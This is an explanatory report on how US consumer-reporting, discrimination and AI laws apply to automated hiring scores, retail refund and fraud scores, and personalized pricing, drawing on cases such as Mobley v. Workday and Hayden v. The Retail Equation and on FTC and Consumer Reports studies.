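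In *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015), four job seekers argued that the results of LinkedIn's "Reference Search" were consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and lost. The tool let a recruiter find people who had worked at the same company as a candidate at the same time. The law firm Mintz (2015) notes that LinkedIn didn't tell the candidate about the search. The judge held that the work histories came from LinkedIn's own dealings with its members, which the Act exempts, and that LinkedIn gathered them to publish them as its members wished.

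The National Law Review lists the same exemption among Eightfold's possible defenses. The exemption would fit a score based only on what Kistler typed into Eightfold's application page, but it would fit less well if the score also used GitHub pages or employers' records. Eightfold's case also differs from LinkedIn's because LinkedIn did not rank anyone.

The CFPB came closer to Eightfold's business in its October 2024 circular on worker scores. A circular sets out how the agency reads a law, and courts don't have to follow it. One example was a phone app that monitors transport workers' driving and gives their employers scores. According to Morgan Lewis (2024), the circular would also have covered a firm that collects data on workers' performance or union activity from some employers and sells it to others. The CFPB said a company could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information if it collected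 people's data to train a scoring algorithm, or if it scored workers with data from anyone other than the employer receiving the score.

That reading would probably have covered Eightfold, which promotes the more than 1.5 billion data points behind its software. One objection is that although a model trained on a million strangers' careers uses their data to assess Kistler, its report contains information only about her. The claim that training alone makes a company a reporting agency is therefore much less certain than the claim that adding outside records about the applicant does. Littler's *The CFPB Cautions Employers About Using Technology to Track, Assess, and Evaluate*, an employer-side reading, stresses that the Act does not govern every paid exchange of information about a person.

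The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, which left job seekers' protection in what FindLaw calls "a legal grey area." The withdrawal also matters for damages, because applicants who cannot prove a loss can collect them only for willful or reckless violations. The applicants' lawyers cite the circular as a reason Eightfold should have known better, but Kistler's applications to PayPal came seven months after the withdrawal. If they can still prove recklessness, a class of one million applicants would be owed at least $100 million, at the Act's minimum of $100 each. A similar California law, also part of the suit, allows $10,000 per person.

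### Rights over a prediction

If Eightfold is a reporting agency, it may not supply a report until the employer certifies that it follows the Act's rules for hiring, including getting the applicant's written permission and giving the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them. The applicants' main complaint is that Eightfold never obtained those certifications. They do not have to prove that any score was wrong or biased.

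Getting a copy of the report would help an applicant more than being asked for permission, which she can hardly refuse. If Microsoft relied on a low score to turn Bhaumik down, it would have had to show her the report first and give her some time to respond. That would have made it hard to send her an automated rejection two days after she applied.

Kistler might get less by asking Eightfold directly. The Act lets people see what is in their files and where it came from, but agencies need not disclose "risk scores or predictors." Eightfold could therefore give her the GitHub page and the inferred skills but withhold the score, which she would then have to get from the employer's copy.

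The right to dispute errors works better for facts than for predictions. Suppose the software gives Ana a score of 3 because it has attached the work history of another woman with the same name. She disputes it, the vendor deletes the record, and the score rises to 4.5. Now suppose every fact is right, but Ana once took a junior job so she could look after her father, and the software marks down her "title progression." She has no wrong entry to point to, and the vendor can check its arithmetic and confirm the 3.

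Even if an applicant's dispute succeeds, it may come too late for her to get the job, as often happens with renters seeking an apartment. If the vendor keeps her profile, the correction would at least carry over to its other customers, as it does at a credit bureau.

It is also unclear what would count as reasonable procedures for the "maximum possible accuracy" of a prediction about somebody's career. The judge in the driving-data case gave one possible answer when he held that the agencies must take steps to make sure insurers understand what the agencies' entries mean. A hiring vendor might likewise have to tell employers that, say, 12 of every 100 past applicants who scored 3 got an offer, and that this rate reflects recruiters' choices as well as the applicants' ability.

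Under the American rules, Ana would still not learn how to get a better score. The EU court's suggestion in the Austrian phone-contract case comes closer, since she could then learn that one more senior job title would have given her a 4.

### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against people like him. Workday sells personnel software to more than 60 percent of the 500 largest American companies. One of Mobley's applications was rejected in less than an hour, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. Workday says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

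Discrimination law mostly applies to employers, so Mobley had to explain why it should apply to Workday, their software supplier. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had handed part of the screening to it. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, reports that Lin allowed applicants across the country to join the age claim in May 2025. In March 2026, it reports, she rejected Workday's argument that federal age law protects only employees, not applicants, from neutral rules with a disparate impact.

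On June 22, 2026, Lin widened the case further. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law does not protect people who live and apply for jobs outside the state. Lin held that it can, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) adds that under California law a vendor is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable.

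Lin also let one applicant, Jill Hughes, pursue a claim that the software uses gaps in a work history as a proxy for illness. She dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Lin did not decide in these rulings whether the software discriminates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday calling the claims false.

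Mobley argues that Workday acts in the employer's place, while Kistler's claim depends on Eightfold being an outsider that sends employers reports. A vendor sued under one theory could cite the other in its defense, but this would probably fail, because a background-check company can work on an employer's behalf and still be a reporting agency. Neither theory would cover a vendor that merely supplies a tool.

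The two cases also require different proof. Mobley and the other plaintiffs must eventually show that Workday's software rejects people from their groups more often. When the EEOC sued Kaplan and lost, it had to guess applicants' races from photographs. Workday has data from many employers, which should help the plaintiffs. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge held that bias tests the company ran at its lawyers' request may be confidential, although the underlying data on how the tools perform is not. The plaintiffs' lawyers may therefore have to repeat tests that Workday has already run.

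A win for Mobley could change whom the software recommends without applicants learning how it rated them, while a win for Kistler could get every score disclosed but leave the ranking the same.

### Laws on AI in hiring

New York City was the first place to require outside tests of hiring software. Since July 2023, employers there may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.

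For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median, then divides it by the share for the group that does best. If 550 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 45 percent divided by 55 percent, or 0.82. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though anyone who sued could use the ratio as evidence. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, which are central to Mobley's case.

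Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to applicants. In a 2024 study led from Cornell University, Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such software and each employer decides for itself whether its tool assists "substantially." An employer that finds a bad ratio also has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies.

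Other states rely on notice to applicants. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, but in June the state withdrew its draft rules on what the notice must contain. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to give the trade name of the tool, the kinds of personal data it analyzes and how it assesses them. Kistler would have learned from such a notice that Eightfold was involved, but she would not have gained a right to see her score or correct the data behind it.

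California's discrimination rules have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025, and agencies may consider whether a company tested for bias. Holland & Hart (2026), a law firm, warns that vendors may count as agents under those rules. Mobley relies on the same theory.

California's legislature went further in August 2026, when it passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act." The bill would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, require a person to check such decisions independently, and ban using these systems to predict workers' behavior. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 as too broad, and had until September 30 to sign or veto this one. The bill requires a human check only for firing and discipline, so it would not have required anyone to read Kistler's application.

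## Scores that companies compute for their own use

When a shop or an app rates its own customers from its own records and does not sell the score, the score usually falls outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which exempts a company's own dealings with a person. The customer then has no right under the Act to a notice, a copy or a correction. Eightfold's applicants, by contrast, can at least argue that an outside company sold employers a report on them. Stores use in-house scores to refuse refunds, platforms use them to turn people away, and sellers use them to set each buyer's price. Often a specialist firm calculates the score, which makes it harder to say whether it is in-house.

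### Refused refunds

The Retail Equation, a company in Irvine, California, scores shoppers who return goods. Shoppers whose returns were refused sued it and seven retailers, including Sephora, CVS and Home Depot. The judge's order in *Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, summarizes their allegations. According to the shoppers, when a customer asks for a refund, the store sends The Retail Equation the customer's history of purchases, returns and payment methods, along with the details on their driver's license, including race, sex, birth date and photograph. The company adds the returns of people who seem connected to the customer by address or family name, considers who else is in the store at the time, and gives the store a risk score.

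The company describes its work more mildly. On its website, quoted in Top Class Actions' *Best Buy, Dick's Sporting Goods, Other Major Chains*, it says it helps retailers warn people whose returns break store policy or "mimic excessive return behaviors," and adds, "Sometimes the transaction is stopped."

If the allegations are right, a store could refuse to let Ana return a coat because her brother, who lives with her, keeps returning shoes, even though every record behind the refusal is accurate.

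Return fraud costs stores money, but even a good score flags many honest customers. If a chain handles 100,000 returns a month and 1,000 of them are fraudulent, a score that flags 80 percent of the fraudulent returns and only 1 percent of the honest ones would stop 800 fraudulent returns and 990 honest ones.

Shoppers can ask The Retail Equation for a "return activity report," and *The Retail Equation Report Errors. Can You Sue for Damages?*, from the plaintiffs' law firm Consumer Attorneys, advises them to do so. The people who sued say the company discloses only part of its data, keeps the score secret and offers no way to correct a mistake.

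### Where the 1970 Act stops

In May 2022 Judge David Carter dismissed the shoppers' claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because the stores did not use the score for any purpose the Act lists. The shoppers argued that a refund involves credit because the store owes them money. Carter answered that this would make the store the borrower, and the Act covers the consumer's eligibility for credit.

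One retailer's contract called The Retail Equation a "consumer reporting agency." Carter held that the label made no difference, and the FTC had taken the same view of Spokeo's disclaimer that it was not one. He did not discuss the Act's provision for a business need in a transaction the person started in his order. That provision covers landlords and could arguably cover a shopper at a returns desk, so another court might see the question differently.

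The shoppers also lost under California's privacy law. It lets individuals sue when poor security exposes their data, but the stores had shared the data on purpose, which Carter called "a business decision to combat retail fraud." He let the invasion of privacy claim continue, mainly because of the alleged use of relatives' records and social networks.

On Carter's reading, the Act also doesn't cover a store that hires an outside scorer if the decision isn't on the list. The Act could apply if the store sold its rating of Ana to a lender deciding on her loan, but the store could argue that it had passed on only its own experience with her.

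### Ratings of trustworthiness

Websites and apps send records of what their users do to Sift, a San Francisco company, which estimates how likely each user is to be a fraudster. The website or app can block a payment or an account when the estimate is high, and the user may learn only that something failed.

In June 2019 the Consumer Education Foundation, a California nonprofit, asked the FTC to investigate companies that secretly score consumers. The complaint covered scores that affect prices, refunds and how well companies treat customers. Harvey Rosenfield helped bring it. He wrote Proposition 103, the measure that keeps credit history out of Californians' car insurance prices. The FTC announced no case in response to the complaint.

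That November, the reporter Kashmir Hill wrote in The New York Times about asking Sift for her file. It ran to more than 400 pages and included every message she had sent to Airbnb hosts, years of food orders through Yelp, and a log of each time she had opened the app of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Thousands of readers then asked for their own files. Sift responded by requiring identification and a selfie, so people had to hand over more data to see what the company already had. Sift has a fair reason for such checks, since a thief could otherwise request someone else's file, but they discourage people from asking.

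Hill's file also shows why Sift is only partly an in-house scorer. If one client's records affect how another client treats the same person, Sift does much of what a credit bureau does.

Airbnb owns a patent on software that would search the internet for signs of a person's trustworthiness, including personality traits such as narcissism. The patent came from Trooly, a startup Airbnb bought in 2017. Airbnb said it did not necessarily use everything in its patents, so a would-be guest can't tell from the patent which parts it uses. The privacy group EPIC complained to the FTC about Airbnb's scoring in February 2020, without any announced result.

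Uber's rider rating is the most open of these scores. Unlike The Retail Equation and Airbnb, Uber lets people see their score. Drivers give riders one to five stars, and the app shows riders their average and, since 2022, how many of each rating they have received. Uber can bar people whose average is far below normal for their area. Riders can't find out which driver gave a low rating or dispute the reason for it.

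### Prices set by personal data

A seller can also score people on how much they are likely to pay. Such a score can disadvantage customers whom a lender would favor. In one example from FTC staff (2025), a pharmacy excludes its regular customers from a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends the discount codes to people who rarely shop there.

In July 2024, the FTC ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice to hand over information. The staff's January 2025 findings drew on documents from six: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey. Together they had at least 250 clients, including grocery, clothing and hardware stores. Their tools could use a person's location, past purchases and browsing, down to mouse movements and how much of a video they watched. Sorting products from cheapest to most expensive could suggest that a shopper was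 short of money. Several companies claimed their tools raised revenue by 2 to 5 percent, or profit margins by 1 to 4 percent.

Clients often supplied their own customer data instead of buying it. A store can therefore use a bureau's methods without using its files.

The findings are better evidence of what the tools can do than of what shoppers pay, because most of the examples were hypothetical and some of the companies objected that their products did not set individual prices at all. Commissioner Ferguson accused the outgoing Democratic majority of rushing out summaries based on a couple of months of documents in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). He soon became the agency's chairman, and the new administration shelved the study along with other projects, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025).

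### Testing prices from outside

Customers see only their own price, so outsiders have to compare many people's screens to find differences. In March and April 2026 the nonprofit Consumer Reports had volunteers check 30 Uber and Lyft routes in 17 states, generally within six minutes of one another. *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (Consumer Reports, 2026) gives a median gap of 42.4 percent between the lowest and highest price groups on a route. On one Florida route, one person saw a fare of $89.05, marked down from $98.95, while another saw $65.95 with no discount. Consumer Reports (2026) adds, in a letter asking the FTC to investigate, that 12.4 percent of the advertised discounts left the rider paying more than the median undiscounted price.

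In its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), Uber denies that it personalizes fares. It argues that demand, traffic and the number of nearby drivers change within seconds, while screenshots show the time only to the minute, and that dozens of people requesting the same ride can look like a surge in demand. It also says that more than 80 percent of the undiscounted fares it saw were within 5 percent of the median, and that the gap between the highest and lowest price is very sensitive to a single outlier.

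A test in Phoenix suggests that most of the difference in fares comes from discounts. Eighteen volunteers recorded Uber fares at 5:47 p.m. The base prices ran from roughly $55 to $60, a gap of about 9 percent, while the prices after discounts ran from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38 percent. The test does not prove that base fares depend on personal data, but what riders pay can, because Uber and Lyft both acknowledge using such data to choose promotions. Neither company has given a full list of the factors it uses.

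An earlier test of the grocery app Instacart found price differences that probably did not depend on who was shopping. In September 2025, 437 people filled identical baskets at the same stores, and researchers could use the data from 193 of them. About 74 percent of the items had more than one price, and the gap on those items averaged 13 percent. Age, race, sex, income and past use of the app did not explain who paid more. Instacart said it assigned shoppers to prices at random.

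Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year. That is 7 percent of a yearly grocery bill of $17,424, so the estimate is correct only if the family always gets the expensive basket. With random assignment, the family would sometimes get the cheap one.

Instacart ended the price tests on December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after the results came out, but it still lets retailers and brands test promotions, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Publicity brought about this change faster than any regulator did, as it had with GM's driving data.

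### What language models add

Older scoring methods need structured variables, such as the number of late payments or returns. Companies also keep emails, chat logs and recorded calls, which people used to have to convert into something a formula could use, but which a language model can now read. The FTC staff's list of possible data sources for pricing tools already included customer support and call-tracking platforms.

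Language models can infer many personal details from ordinary writing. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave several models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Today's models are far more capable. Personality seems harder to infer. In 2025 Jianfeng Zhu and colleagues tested three models on 555 interviews, and the models' ratings correlated poorly with people's own questionnaire answers, at 0.27 or less.

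Low accuracy may not stop a company from using such ratings, because a weak signal can still be profitable across millions of customers. Employers have continued to use credit reports despite similarly thin evidence.

Suppose Ana writes to a furniture store: "Could I pay after the 28th? I'm between jobs and my mother has just moved in." A model could record that she is unemployed, short of cash and caring for a parent. If the store had bought those facts from a reporting agency to decide whether to let her pay later, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would entitle her to a notice and a chance to dispute them, but it gives her neither right when the store infers them from her own message. A lender that turned her down would still have to give its main reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but a store that only withheld a discount would owe her no explanation under either law.

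Limits on data sources are also weaker when companies can infer the missing information. A store that can't buy medical records might guess at a customer's illness from what she buys. The guess may be wrong, and the customer can't correct an entry she doesn't know exists. Companies have published little about how often they use models this way, and the FTC staff noted that the documents they received did not fully explain how some tools reached their inferences.

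### Laws that attach to the decision

Like Article 22 of the GDPR, some newer laws apply when software makes or shapes certain decisions about a person, no matter who supplied the data. They can therefore cover a company's in-house scores. California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and according to Epstein Becker Green, the rules take effect on January 1, 2027.

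Colorado was supposed to be the first state to require companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI, run risk programs and assess their systems every year, under its 2024 AI Act. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. On April 27 a federal judge froze enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which dropped the risk programs and yearly assessments. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

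The table compares these laws with New York's act on algorithmic prices, which has been in force since November 2025.

| | California's rules | Colorado's SB 26-189 | New York's pricing act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Jobs, housing, lending, education, health care | The same, plus insurance and essential government services | Prices |
| How much software counts | It replaces human judgment, or nearly does | It "materially influences" the decision | It sets the price using personal data |
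| Notice | Before use, plus an explanation on request | Of the software's use, plus disclosures after a bad outcome | Next to the price |
| Opt-out | Yes, with exceptions, including when the company offers a human appeal | Not one of the law's main elements | No |
| Appeal | To a person, if the company chooses that over an opt-out | Human review | No |

Colorado's threshold is lower than California's. Having an employee properly weigh a score along with other evidence could take a company outside California's rules but not Colorado's. Under Colorado's law, a bad outcome includes a materially worse price, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). An in-house score that raised Ana's rent could therefore count. One that raised her taxi fare or denied her a refund probably would not, because the covered areas listed in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado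 Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) include neither rides nor refunds. Holland & Knight (2026) also notes special accommodations for insurers and creditors, two of the heaviest users of scores.

Colorado's new law is due to apply from January 1, 2027, if the attorney general finishes the required rules in time. Within 28 days of the final rules, xAI may still ask the court to block the law.

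New York's act requires a company to state: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Groundwork Collaborative points out that the notice leaves out which data the company used, whether the price went up or down, and what the customer can do about it. In January 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, complained that Instacart had hidden its disclosures behind fine print.

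Connecticut and Maryland became the first states to ban some forms of personalized pricing in 2026, and by April more than 60 state bills to ban it or require its disclosure were pending, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). A ban that covers only prices based on personal data would not have stopped Instacart's tests if the company really did assign prices at random.

The FTC returned to the subject under Ferguson in August 2026, when it proposed a policy on personalized pricing. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) quotes the agency conceding that Congress had not given it power to ban the practice in all circumstances. Under the proposal, a company whose customers would reasonably expect one price for everybody should disclose that the price is personal and "the basis for that personalization," according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement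 framework for personalized pricing* (2026). That would tell people more than New York's notice does. In October the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to explain how they use personalized prices.

### Fraud, cost and cheaper prices

Companies that look for fraud say openness helps fraudsters. If a store announced that it refuses the sixth return without a receipt, thieves would stop at five. This is a good reason to keep the formula and its cutoffs secret, and California's rules let companies withhold details that would weaken their defenses if disclosed. It is a much weaker reason to hide the underlying records. Ana could learn that the store had counted her brother's shoes against her without learning the cutoff.

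The staff time needed for human review depends on the decision. The imaginary chain above refuses 1,790 returns a month. If one in five of those customers appealed and each appeal took 15 minutes, the time Germany's parliament allowed for challenges to automated scores, the chain would need about 90 hours of staff time a month. Reviewing prices would take far more. Uber says it handles nearly 1.7 million trips and deliveries an hour, too many for people to review even a small share of the fares by hand. That may be why the pricing laws rely on disclosure or bans instead of appeals.

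Sellers also argue that personal prices help many customers. Consumer Reports cites a 2017 study in which two University of Chicago professors found that personalization could raise one company's profits by 55 percent even though more than six in ten customers would pay less. Those customers would lose their discounts under a ban, much as drivers with good credit would pay more if car insurers couldn't use credit history. But an insurer charges more to people it expects to cost more, while a personalized price can go up simply because the buyer is unlikely to leave. Gretchen Forsyth, a 75-year-old near Las Vegas who is legally blind, told Consumer Reports that she feels "trapped" because she has no other reliable way to get to the doctor.
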